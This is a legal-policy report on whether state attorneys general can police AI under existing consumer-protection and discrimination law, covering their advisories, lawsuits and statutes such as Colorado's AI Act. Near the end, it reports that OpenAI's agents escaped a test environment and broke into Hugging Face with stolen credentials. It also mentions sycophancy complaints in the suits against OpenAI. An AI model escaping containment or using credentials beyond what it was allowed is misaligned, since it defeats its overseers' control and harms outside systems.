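# State attorneys general on AI: whether existing law is enough or new statutes are needed

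## What the four attorneys general said

Between April 2024 and January 2025, the attorneys general of Massachusetts, Oregon, New Jersey and California each told businesses in published guidance that existing laws apply to artificial intelligence (AI). Most of those laws are decades old and cover familiar wrongs such as false advertising, defective goods and discrimination in hiring or housing. People soon began citing the guidance in the debate over whether states need special AI statutes. Some argue that such statutes are unnecessary if the old laws reach AI, while others argue that the old laws lack duties that only a legislature can create.

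A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer. Voters elect the attorney general in Massachusetts, Oregon and California, and the governor appoints the one in New Jersey. The office represents the state in court and sues companies on the public's behalf, often under a UDAP law, a state statute against unfair or deceptive acts or practices in trade. Legislatures wrote these statutes in general language so that officials could use them against schemes nobody had thought of yet. The law firm Orrick, in *Massachusetts Attorney General Shares Artificial Intelligence Guidance* (2024), said that the statutes define their key terms loosely and give attorneys general broad powers.

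An attorney general advisory is a published statement of how that officer reads existing law. It creates no new duty, and a court can disagree with it. It matters in practice because the attorney general decides whom the state will sue. New Jersey's guidance states in its first footnote that it "does not impose any new or additional requirements" and that officials will not enforce it in place of the statute. The Massachusetts advisory has a stronger legal basis, because the state's attorney general has statutory power to make rules defining unfair and deceptive acts, and the advisory ties its list to rules already in force. A company that objects there has to argue that a binding rule does not apply to its AI product.

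### Massachusetts, April 2024

Andrea Campbell issued her advisory on 16 April 2024. According to Orrick, no state attorney general had given businesses guidance on AI before. In her press release, which the National Consumer Law Center (2024) carries on its website, she said that consumer-protection, anti-discrimination and data-security laws apply to AI as they would anywhere else.

The Massachusetts Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Advisory on the Application of the Commonwealth’s Consumer Protection ...* begins with a complaint that sellers promise their systems are accurate and fair, yet also call them a "black box" whose workings they do not know. Consumers cannot test the systems and mostly cannot opt out of them. Campbell's office sees the remedy in Chapter 93A, the state's UDAP law. The state's highest court described that law in 1983 as a flexible set of guidelines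 meant to "grow and change with the times". Its regulations define "product" to include intangible goods and services, so software needs no special treatment.

The office then lists practices it calls "unfair or deceptive". They include advertising a function that an AI system lacks, supplying a system that is defective or impractical for its advertised purpose, and misrepresenting a system's reliability or safety. The office's examples of such misrepresentation include passing off human work as full automation and making "untested and unverified" claims that a system is as accurate as a person, free from bias, proof against misuse or compliant with the law. The list also covers using deepfakes, cloned voices or chatbots to trick people into a deal or into handing over personal information. A catch-all item covers any breach of a state law that protects public health, safety or welfare.

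The boldest item concerns systems that work in the laboratory and fail outside it. Campbell's office treats as unfair and deceptive the sale or use of a system "not robust enough to perform appropriately in a real-world environment". Under existing law, goods carry a warranty that they are fit for their ordinary purpose, and a regulation makes breach of warranty a violation of Chapter 93A. The state's highest court agreed in 1990 that such a breach is "generally" a violation. Campbell's office adds its own conclusion that a system that does well in testing and badly in the field is unfit, so selling it breaks the law even without a false statement or an intent to deceive. Most machine-learning systems do somewhat worse on live data than on test data, so which systems this covers depends largely on the word "appropriately", for which the office gave no threshold.

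Outside the list, the office interpreted Chapter 151B, the state's anti-discrimination law, as forbidding developers, suppliers and users to deploy technology with the "purpose or effect" of disadvantaging people because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. That reading is broad for developers, because the law's hiring provisions address employers and cover an outside company mainly if it aids or abets an employer's violation. The advisory doesn't discuss that requirement. The office also used more cautious wording here, saying that a breach of Chapter 151B "may constitute" an unfair practice under Chapter 93A. Campbell also reminded companies to safeguard the personal information in their AI systems, and lenders to give specific reasons for refusing a loan even when a model made the decision.

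### Oregon, December 2024

Ellen Rosenblum published her guidance on 24 December 2024. Regulatory Oversight described it as one of her last acts in office and noted that Oregon had no specific AI law (*Oregon AG Rosenblum Issues AI Guidance for Businesses*, 2025). Dan Rayfield succeeded her a week later (Rosenblum, *A Farewell Message from AG Rosenblum*, 2024).

The Oregon Department of Justice's *What you should know about how Oregon’s laws may affect your company’s ...* (2024) has the chattiest tone of the four ("think again!") and the loosest definition of AI. In a footnote, the department declined to define AI precisely and used the term for new products that pass the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal for judging whether a machine's behavior is indistinguishable from a person's. Taken literally, this excludes a program that reads a lease application and returns a score, although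 the department's own examples include one. The slip probably doesn't matter in court, because a law on misrepresentation applies whatever the product is. A statute whose duties begin only when a product counts as AI would need a more precise definition.

Under the Unlawful Trade Practices Act, Oregon's UDAP law, a seller must disclose any known material defect when it delivers a product. The department applied this to a developer or deployer (the business that puts a system to use) that "knows or has reason to know" that a product tends to give wrong or misleading answers and does not warn buyers and users. "Reason to know" is a little broader than "known", and because it is common knowledge that chatbots often make things up, hardly any chatbot seller could plead ignorance. The department also wrote that a business "may violate" the act if it uses a chatbot that poses as a human, AI-written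 fake reviews, a "flash sale" that runs all year, or pricing software that gouges customers during a declared emergency.

Oregon's guidance uses firmer language on privacy, where the Oregon Consumer Privacy Act sets out specific duties. Developers that train AI on personal data must disclose it in a clear privacy notice. For sensitive data, such as health or ethnic background, they must first obtain explicit consent. A company that collected data for another purpose must ask for consent before using it to train AI; changing its privacy notice or terms of use afterward is not enough. People may withdraw consent, and the company then has 15 days to stop processing their data. A developer that buys a data set may take on the same duties as the company that collected it. Consumers can also opt out of AI profiling in significant decisions; the department gives housing, education and lending as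 examples.

The guidance covers discrimination only briefly. Its one example is a rental management company whose AI mortgage-approval system denies loans to qualified applicants from certain neighborhoods or ethnic backgrounds because it was trained on biased data. The department said the company "may violate" the Oregon Equality Act but did not explain what an applicant would have to prove.

### New Jersey, January 2025

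The New Jersey Office of the Attorney General, under Matthew Platkin, addressed what Oregon left out. Its press release of 9 January, *Attorney General Platkin and Division on Civil Rights Announce New Guidance* (2025), introduced guidance on a single statute, the Law Against Discrimination, which covers employment, housing, credit, contracting and places open to the public.

The New Jersey Office of the Attorney General and Division on Civil Rights' *Guidance on Algorithmic Discrimination and the New Jersey Law Against Discrimination* (2025) avoids the problem of defining AI by covering any technology that automates all or part of a human decision, including simple decision trees. It also spends several pages on how these tools can become biased without anyone intending it. In one example, a federal tax agency tool that predicted *how likely* people were to have misreported their taxes disproportionately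 selected lower-income and Black taxpayers for audit. After it was redesigned to predict *how much* tax people had underreported, it selected more people who were richer and not Black.

New Jersey's law recognizes two main forms of discrimination, and the guidance applies both to the use of software. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic. A landlord commits it by using a tool built to exclude tenants with housing vouchers, or by running a screening algorithm only on Black applicants. Treating people differently because of a close proxy for the characteristic also counts. The guidance gives the example of a landlord who wants immigrant tenants because he expects them to complain less, and uses a tool that selects applicants with a taxpayer number instead of a Social Security number. He discriminates by national origin even though the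 tool never considers it.

Disparate impact exists when a neutral-looking practice falls disproportionately hard on a protected group, even without such a design or any intent to discriminate. The practice is unlawful unless it is necessary to achieve a "substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest" and no less discriminatory alternative would achieve the same interest. Whether a company tested its tool for bias may count as evidence on whether such an alternative exists.

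A third route is reasonable accommodation, the duty to adjust a practice for someone's disability, religion, pregnancy or breastfeeding. A typing test that cannot register a non-standard keyboard mismeasures a disabled applicant who uses one. Software that flags unusual breaks may single out an employee whose employer has agreed to give her extra break time to express milk. If the employer disciplines her based on the software's output, it may break the law.

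The attorneys general said that a company is liable for discrimination that results from its use of a tool, even if a third party built the tool or the company does not understand how it works.

Most of this is now binding under the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025), which took effect on 15 December 2025. In *New Jersey Codifies Existing Disparate-Impact Rules* (2025), the law firm Morgan Lewis judged that the rules largely restate a test the state's courts had long applied, and identified AI-driven hiring tools as a likely focus of enforcement. By contrast, an executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact, as Jaworski and Bernstein (2026) recount in *N.J. Attorney General Preserves Disparate Impact Theory of Lending Discrimination for Borrowers*.

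### California, January 2025

Rob Bonta issued two advisories on 13 January 2025, one for businesses in general and one for healthcare. He said in a statement that California's economy "is not the wild west" (Bloomberg Law, *California Attorney General Warns Businesses on AI Compliance*, 2025).

His main tool is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. The word "unlawful" makes the statute unusually broad, because the state can treat a breach of almost any other law as unfair competition. For example, an employer whose software discriminates breaks the Fair Employment and Housing Act, and the attorney general can add an unfair-competition claim on the same facts. The general advisory applies this approach to civil rights and privacy law. The healthcare advisory does the same for hospitals, insurers and their suppliers, and warns about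 practices such as an insurer using AI to override doctors' views on necessary treatment.

Unlike the other three, Bonta also listed new California statutes written for AI alongside the old laws. Some of the new statutes had taken effect on 1 January. A reader can take the list as a sign that the old laws needed supplementing, or simply as a checklist for compliance officers. Lawyers at McDermott Will & Schulte, in *California AG Issues Two AI Legal Advisories* (2025), were more struck by his use of the old laws, which they saw as a willingness to push the limits of applying them to AI.

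### One résumé screener in four states

Suppose an employer buys a program that scans résumés and selects which applicants a recruiter will see. The vendor sells it as "free from bias". Five hundred men and five hundred women apply. Although nobody set the program to prefer men, it passes 200 of the men (40%) and 120 of the women (24%).

The vendor's legal risk comes mainly from its sales pitch. In Massachusetts, "free from bias" is on Campbell's list almost word for word, and Chapter 93A covers dealings between businesses as well as sales to consumers. The state would have to prove that the vendor made the claim without testing to support it. The gap between men and women would help the state's case but is not strictly necessary, since the offense is making an unverified claim. If the vendor tested the program on a different pool of applicants and found no gap, the misrepresentation charge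 would be weaker. The state would then rely on the charge about real-world robustness, because the program failed in use after passing its tests.

California's general advisory has a nearly identical item on claiming without basis that a system is free from bias. Campbell wrote that such conduct "is" unfair or deceptive, while Bonta wrote that it "may be" unlawful. This difference is probably smaller than it looks. Campbell could be firmer because she had regulations that already label misrepresentation and breach of warranty as violations, but neither wording binds a judge.

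A claim against the vendor is harder to make in Oregon, because the state's trade-practices act covers goods and services that people obtain primarily for personal, family or household purposes. Hiring software does not fit that description. The department wrote that a developer may be liable to "downstream consumers" for misrepresentations it never made to them directly. But a job applicant is not obviously a consumer, and this looks like the weakest of the claims against the vendor. New Jersey's guidance does not address the vendor's sales claims, because the one statute it discusses concerns discrimination. It urges vendors to test their tools and places liability on the businesses that the statute covers, here the employer.

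All four states rely on discrimination law against the employer. A disparate-treatment claim would need evidence that the program sorts by sex or by a close stand-in for it, such as membership in a women's college club. Without that evidence, the case is a disparate-impact one, and New Jersey's rules set out what each side must prove.

The applicant must first identify the practice that causes the gap and support her case with empirical evidence. The rules expressly allow selection rates by gender as evidence, but a few anecdotes are not enough. Her statistical evidence is strong, since women pass at 60% of the men's rate. Under the 1978 federal guidelines, which New Jersey uses as non-binding guidance, anything below 80% is generally a warning sign, and 160 women would have had to pass to reach that mark. The gap is also unlikely to be due to chance, because it is about 5.4 standard deviations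 and courts usually consider two or three significant.

The burden then moves to the employer, who must show that the screening is job-related and consistent with business necessity. This too takes evidence, for instance that people with high scores turn out to do the job better. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing a less discriminatory alternative. Say the program has a setting that ignores career breaks, and with it switched on 180 men and 165 women pass, all about as well suited to the work. The recruiter now has 345 résumés to read instead of 320. In the Division's first draft the alternative had to be "equally effective", and the employer might have pointed to those 25 extra résumés. The Division struck the phrase, over the protests of business groups, and explained that an alternative may cost somewhat more time or money. (In housing cases the landlord has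 to prove that no such alternative exists, which is a good deal harder.)

The draft rules came close to letting an employer defend itself by saying it had relied on the vendor's promise. In one example, an employer using a selection algorithm bought from a vendor was liable "unless the employer took reasonable steps" to check it. The New Jersey branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected that companies would read the example as a safe harbor, and the Division deleted it. Employers must still take reasonable steps to check a vendor's product, but doing so is not a complete defense if the product discriminates anyway. The Division repeated the point about vendors' tools in a set of answers for employers in March 2026, as Boudjalis (2026) reports in *New Jersey Disparate Impact Rules*.

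The other three documents also cover the employer, but in less detail. Campbell's office cited a 2012 ruling that Chapter 151B covers practices that are fair in form but discriminatory in operation, so the same figures would be enough to start a case in Massachusetts. Oregon's department wrote only that biased outcomes "may trigger" the state's anti-discrimination laws. In California, the employer would face claims under the Fair Employment and Housing Act as well as the unfair-competition claim.

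All of this assumes that someone outside the company can get the selection rates, but the employer holds them. The ACLU branch asked the Division to look for ways to make companies disclose their use of automated tools. The Division replied that notice requirements did not belong in rules on disparate impact. Most of the 380 women the program turned down would have no way of knowing that a program had read their résumés.

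## The case that existing law is enough

The four attorneys general said that old laws apply to AI. Many opponents of AI-specific statutes (laws that impose duties because a product or decision uses AI) make the stronger claim that the old laws are enough. The advisories can't show whether that is true, because a law can apply to a harm without being enough to deal with it. Fraud statutes, for example, apply to every scam email, even when nobody ever finds the sender. Bonta also listed California's new AI statutes alongside its old laws, which suggests he thought the new ones added something.

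To show that existing law is enough, opponents of a new statute have to argue that the statute would prevent too little extra harm to justify its drawbacks. It isn't reasonable to expect existing law to prevent all harm, because no law does.

### Virginia's veto

Glenn Youngkin, then governor of Virginia, appealed to existing law when he vetoed House Bill 2094, the High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act, on 24 March 2025. The legislature had narrowly passed it the month before. According to Baker Botts's *Virginia Governor Vetoes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill*, the bill covered AI systems that make consequential decisions in education, employment, financial services, health care and legal services. Companies would have had to assess the impact of these systems, document them, manage their risks and let people ask for a review of an adverse decision.

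Governor Youngkin called Virginia's AI bill "a burdensome artificial intelligence regulatory framework" and warned of "turning back the clock on Virginia's economic growth". Baker McKenzie's *Governor Youngkin Nixes Virginia AI Bill* reports that he also pointed to laws on discrimination, privacy, data use and libel that already protect the public.

Business had lobbied for the veto. In a letter to Youngkin on 19 February, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) wrote that existing laws "already cover many AI activities". It said AI regulation "should rely on existing laws first" and that lawmakers should add new rules only if those laws "do not adequately address potential harms". This position is more cautious than saying that existing law is enough, since the Chamber claimed only partial coverage and left room for a new statute if someone finds a gap. In effect, it put the burden of proof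 on the bill's supporters.

### Why general rules could do the job

UDAP laws are worded broadly enough to cover new forms of deception. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI notes that the state's supreme court defined deception in 2003 as any representation, omission or practice likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to the consumer's detriment. A vendor's made-up accuracy figure can meet that definition without any amendment to the statute.

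General law also bases liability on harm, whatever technology is used. A landlord who turns away a protected group is liable whether he relies on a neural network, a spreadsheet or his own judgment. A statute that starts from the technology has to define it, and Oregon's Turing-test footnote shows how easily a definition can go wrong. Virginia's bill had a related problem, because it would have required paperwork for a harmless hiring tool without covering a harmful chatbot that makes no decisions about anyone.

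A second set of rules would also add compliance costs. The bill would have cost AI developers nearly $30 million, according to Mondaq's *Virginia's Governor Vetos AI Bill*, and Youngkin argued that the burden would be greatest for small firms without large legal departments. The figure is hard to weigh without an estimate of the harm the bill would have prevented. The Chamber said the bill might conflict with existing Virginia law, and such conflicts can hurt consumers as well as companies. A company that has completed the paperwork required by a new statute may use it as a defense when a rejected applicant sues for discrimination. New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights deleted an example from its draft rules to prevent a similar argument.

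All of this depends on companies expecting to get caught. Suppose a biased lending model would cost a lender $2.5 million if the state found out, and testing for bias costs $500,000. A lender that puts its chance of getting caught at one in ten faces an expected loss of $250,000, so it saves money by not testing. After the veto, the National Law Review told Virginia companies they were not "off the hook", because a tool that produces biased hiring or unfair consumer outcomes could still make them liable. That is right, but the liability depends on somebody noticing the outcome.

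### The first settlements

Since 2024 the states have used existing law against AI companies in several matters.

| Action | Law invoked | Status in December 2026 | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and Pieces Technologies, 2024 | Texas UDAP law | Settled | None |
| Massachusetts and Earnest Operations, 2025 | Chapter 93A and fair-lending law | Settled | $2.5 million |
| Subpoena of OpenAI by a reported 42 states, June 2026 | No violation alleged | Investigation | None |
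| Florida against OpenAI, June 2026 | UDAP law, negligence, product liability, fraud, public nuisance | Pending in state court | Seeks damages and up to $10,000 per willful violation |
| Eight more states against OpenAI, October 2026 | State consumer-protection laws | Pending in state courts | Seek penalties |

The Texas case closely matches the advisories, although it came before three of them. Pieces, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes patients' conditions for hospital staff. The Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* says that at least four major Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data in real time. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (seriously wrong or misleading output) below one in 100,000. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* reports that Texas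 found the figure "likely inaccurate" and alleged that it "may have violated" the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act.

A claim this precise is easier to investigate because the state can ask to see the testing behind it. To be 95% sure that its rate of severe errors is below one in 100,000, a company must check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors.

Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024) notes that Pieces paid nothing but accepted a number of obligations. The company also conceded nothing, saying that Paxton's press release "misrepresents" the agreement and insisting that it had described its accuracy correctly, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Pieces added that the industry has no agreed way of classifying hallucinations by risk.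 That is a fair point about the field, but it is a poor defense for a company that had just published a figure for its own accuracy.

Massachusetts pursued a discrimination case, which is harder to prove. In July 2025 Campbell's office announced that Earnest Operations, a student lender, would pay $2.5 million. The office alleged that Earnest had not tested its underwriting models for unequal effects. One model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, so it marked applicants down for other people's defaults. The office said that this penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more than white ones. It also objected to a rule that automatically rejected applicants who were neither citizens nor green card holders.

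Neither state needed a statute written for AI. The Massachusetts terms required Earnest to adopt written policies for its models, test them for fairness and report to the attorney general. Virginia's bill would have required broadly similar precautions from every company it covered. Supporters of existing law can say that Massachusetts put the burden only on the lender accused of causing harm. Supporters of new statutes can reply that Earnest had to take these precautions only after applicants had been rejected.

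When a company settles, it pays or promises something to end the dispute, and no judge decides whether the state read its law correctly. Earnest's payment is evidence that the disparate-impact theory worried the lender's lawyers, but it doesn't show how a Massachusetts court would rule on that theory.

### The states against OpenAI

The actions against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, are much bigger, and the company is contesting the claims. On 12 June 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served it with a subpoena on behalf of a coalition of 42 states, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. The states want records on advertising, user engagement, health data and the treatment of minors and older people. They also asked about sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of telling users what they want to hear. Uko notes in *OpenAI hit with sweeping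 probe from massive coalition* that the subpoena is not a finding of wrongdoing. OpenAI said it was cooperating and would "engage constructively" with the states, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reports.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. Quartz (2026) lists four counts of deceptive and unfair trade practices, two each of negligence and product liability, and one each of fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. All ten rest on general law, and Uthmeier's office disclaimed any federal claim. Separately, Florida prosecutors had opened a criminal investigation after they read ChatGPT's conversations with the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

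The deception count most resembles the advisories. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe while knowing that it often gives false or dangerous information, and that its advertisements do not mention errors. One quoted claim is Altman's description of a 2025 model as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". A court may treat this as ordinary boasting, which is much harder to disprove than Pieces' claimed error rate. The claims about safety for teenagers look more promising for the state because they are more specific and parents plausibly relied on them.

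Florida also says that ChatGPT deceives people by using first-person pronouns and emotional language. Oregon's guidance had warned about chatbots that pose as humans, but most ChatGPT users know they are typing to a machine. Florida would have to persuade a judge that a reasonable consumer can know this and still be misled.

Another count relies on a federal statute, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires parental consent before an online service collects personal information from a child under 13, if the service is directed at children or knows that it is dealing with one. Florida's UDAP law, much like California's, treats a breach of other laws against unfair practices as a violation of its own, so the state pleads the alleged breach as a Florida violation. The maximum penalty is $10,000 for each willful violation, and "willful" includes cases where the company should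 have known. The state says ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida. If a court counted one violation for each of a million users, the maximum penalty would be $10 billion, although nothing yet suggests that a court would count that way.

The only reported ruling in the case so far is about whether it belongs in state or federal court. OpenAI moved the suit to federal court, where it was assigned to Judge Aileen Cannon (Breckenridge, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). In September the federal court sent it back. It held that a state claim based on a breach of federal law did not give it jurisdiction, and that federal law had not taken over the field so completely that the state's claims became federal ones (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). The ruling helps states that borrow federal standards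 and want to stay in their own courts, but it does not address whether OpenAI deceived anyone.

Uthmeier then went much further. On 28 September he moved for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to bar Florida's minors from ChatGPT, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). He cited incidents in which OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. In August, fifteen states led by Iowa had already demanded an explanation of that breach, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). UDAP laws cover conduct in trade, and it is a stretch to apply one to the model involved, which was experimental and had not yet been sold.

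The court appears not to have ruled on the injunction by early December. If Uthmeier wins it, existing law will prove very powerful, perhaps more powerful than the businesses that praise it would like. Virginia's bill at least told companies in advance what to document. Under Florida's motion, one judge in Highlands County would use a statute that doesn't mention models or guardrails to set the terms on which a company in San Francisco may build its next model.

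Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts: Iowa, Arizona, Nebraska, Kansas, Arkansas, Montana, West Virginia and Idaho. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people toward suicide or violence. Arizona says ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents what they have told it. *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that the states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) describes all eight as consumer-protection suits and mentions no AI-specific statute.

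In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement and stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram, which resolved claims by nearly every state. The settlement gives states a model to copy and is probably the best evidence that general law can make a very large technology company change its practices. But it came about three years after the main wave of state suits in 2023, and the safety measures bind only Meta, though Levy notes that the company quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones.

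OpenAI says that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect". It cites parental controls, break reminders and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that it introduced in August. It also says that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. That average can hide a small number of very heavy users, the ones the states are worried about. WTXL reported that, after Florida sued, a spokesperson said that "pointing to this work will not bring a child back" but that the company was committed to getting it right.

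OpenAI has explained its legal defense more clearly in three private suits over the Florida State shooting. It argues that it is not liable for a criminal's use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a "product", according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If Florida's state courts accepted the second argument, Uthmeier could lose his two product-liability counts. The argument would not defeat his UDAP counts, because the UDAP statute covers services as well as goods.

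OpenAI also told the states that it wants policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". As a defendant, OpenAI has obvious reasons to say this, but its complaint is about case-by-case enforcement, which is how existing law works. That complaint fits poorly with the view that existing law is enough.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most useful court rulings so far come from a private lawsuit. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and employers had turned him down every time. He sued Workday, not the employers, under federal discrimination laws that long predate modern AI. Those laws mainly govern employers, but they define an employer to include its agents.

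In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in Northern California, let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Mobley had alleged that employers handed part of a traditional hiring task to the software, which rejected some applicants and recommended others. Lin saw no reason in the statutes to treat the delegation differently because software did the work. She rejected Mobley's alternative theory that Workday was an employment agency.

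Judge Lin's ruling in Mobley v. Workday is better evidence than any settlement for the view that existing law is enough, because she applied an old word, "agent", to a software vendor over the vendor's objection. The ruling also offers a way to hold vendors liable that New Jersey's guidance leaves aside, and it supports the broad reading of developers' liability in Massachusetts. But Lin was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true. She did not find that Workday had discriminated, and other courts are free to disagree with her.

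State law came into the case later, and Workday argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. At a hearing in June 2026, Lin called that position "odd" and said it would expose the California company to "the laws of all 50 states", according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. She then refused to dismiss the claims (Sellers 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The claims rest on the Fair Employment and Housing Act, which Bonta's advisory also applies to AI, and on Workday's California headquarters (Morgan 2026, *Lin lets California FEHA claims proceed in Workday Lawsuit*).

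The parties now dispute whether applicants can sue together. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed people to join a collective claim for age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have done so. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked her to break up that group and to refuse broader classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Workday says those classes could include millions of applicants. It called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The plaintiffs challenge three features. Workday says that two different companies built them and that each customer switches them on and configures them.

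If every customer sets up the tool differently, the applicants may have no single practice to challenge together. And the more the customers control, the less Workday looks like an agent doing a job they delegated to it. The applicants need evidence that the software scored or ranked people in much the same way regardless of who was hiring, and Workday and its customers hold most of that evidence. If Lin breaks up the group, many of the 15,000 would have to sue on their own over jobs they might not have got anyway, and few lawyers would take those cases.

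## The case for statutes written for AI

The applicants suing Workday depend on evidence that Workday and its customers hold. Supporters of AI-specific statutes think this problem is typical of general law, which lets people sue over a harm but rarely requires anyone to tell them about it.

### What general law leaves out

Most people, like the rejected women in the résumé example, never learn that software scored them, so they cannot complain about it. Opponents of new statutes reply that an attorney general can subpoena records without waiting for a complaint, and that lenders already have to give reasons for refusing credit. But an attorney general still needs some suspicion to start from, and lenders give reasons because Congress requires them to. A better reply is that a legislature could make employers explain every rejection, whether a person or a program decided it. That would solve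 the problem without defining AI, though it would still take a new statute and would cost employers more.

Advocates also argue that opaque models make cause and unequal effect hard to prove. This is truer when a harm has many possible causes. To win damages over a suicide, a family would have to show what a chatbot's replies contributed, and the same words typed twice may produce different replies. A disparate-impact case depends on outcomes, so a woman who can show that 40% of men and 24% of women passed doesn't have to explain how the model works. In one respect software is easier to test than a recruiter, because an expert can run a résumé through it twice, changing only the name. That works if the company kept the version it was using at the time, which general law seldom requires.

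Enforcement under general law also tends to come late. Opponents answer that the threat of a suit deters companies beforehand, and people can sometimes bring claims early too. *New Jersey Doubles Down on Disparate Impact as Federal Enforcement Pulls Back*, from The Employer Handbook, notes that an employer's policy need not be in use for New Jersey's rules to matter. But an outsider still has to know about the policy to challenge it.

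The lack of a duty to test is probably the most serious gap in existing law for ordinary AI products. A company that tests its hiring program and finds a disparity between men and women has created evidence for a future plaintiff, which it could have avoided by not testing. Fear of liability therefore leads some companies to test and others to avoid testing. A statutory duty would make testing mandatory, though opponents fairly reply that some companies will respond with paperwork instead of serious tests.

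A statute can also require yearly incident reports from every operator, which a consumer-protection suit doesn't produce. Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, makes operators report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, and the state must publish the data, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026). A rising count could mean either more users in crisis or better detection.

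General law is least suited to catastrophic risks. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face with stolen credentials. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026) says that the same acts "if perpetrated by a human, would have likely constituted criminal conduct". Computer-crime laws generally require a person who meant to break in, and UDAP laws require conduct in trade. Hugging Face could perhaps sue OpenAI for negligence, but such a suit is a reasonable remedy only when the damage is modest, not when a disaster costs more than the developer owns.

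California and New York have passed laws to address that kind of risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems) to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. That is at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. Attorneys general can use an advisory to warn a company against publishing a false safety framework, but they can't use it to require the company to publish a framework at all. Once a framework is public, officials can check the company's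 conduct against specific promises.

### Colorado's first attempt

Colorado is the main test of a broad AI statute for everyday decisions. Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205, usually called the Colorado AI Act, in May 2024. It applied to "high-risk" systems used in decisions on jobs, loans, housing, insurance, education and health care. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, the act mainly required companies to run risk-management programs, assess the impact of their systems, take "reasonable care" to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and let people seek corrections and appeal. Companies also had to tell the attorney general about known or reasonably foreseeable discrimination, as Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes. Only the attorney general could enforce the act.

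The state's leaders had doubts from the start. In a letter of June 2024, Polis and others promised to "minimize unintended consequences associated with its implementation". Elon Musk's AI company later quoted the letter in its complaint against the act (xAI, 2026). In May 2025 Polis, four other politicians and Attorney General Phil Weiser, who was supposed to enforce the act, asked the legislature to delay it until January 2027. Several competing bills failed, and at the last minute the legislature delayed the act only until 30 June 2026.

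xAI sued on 9 April 2026. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* summarizes its claims: the act compelled speech and discriminated by viewpoint, regulated companies outside Colorado, was too vague, and denied equal protection. The U.S. Department of Justice joined on xAI's side. On 27 April a federal magistrate judge barred the state from enforcing the act for the time being, as McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* recounts. The order left the constitutional questions open. It gave xAI 28 days to renew its challenge once Colorado issued final rules or passed a replacement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

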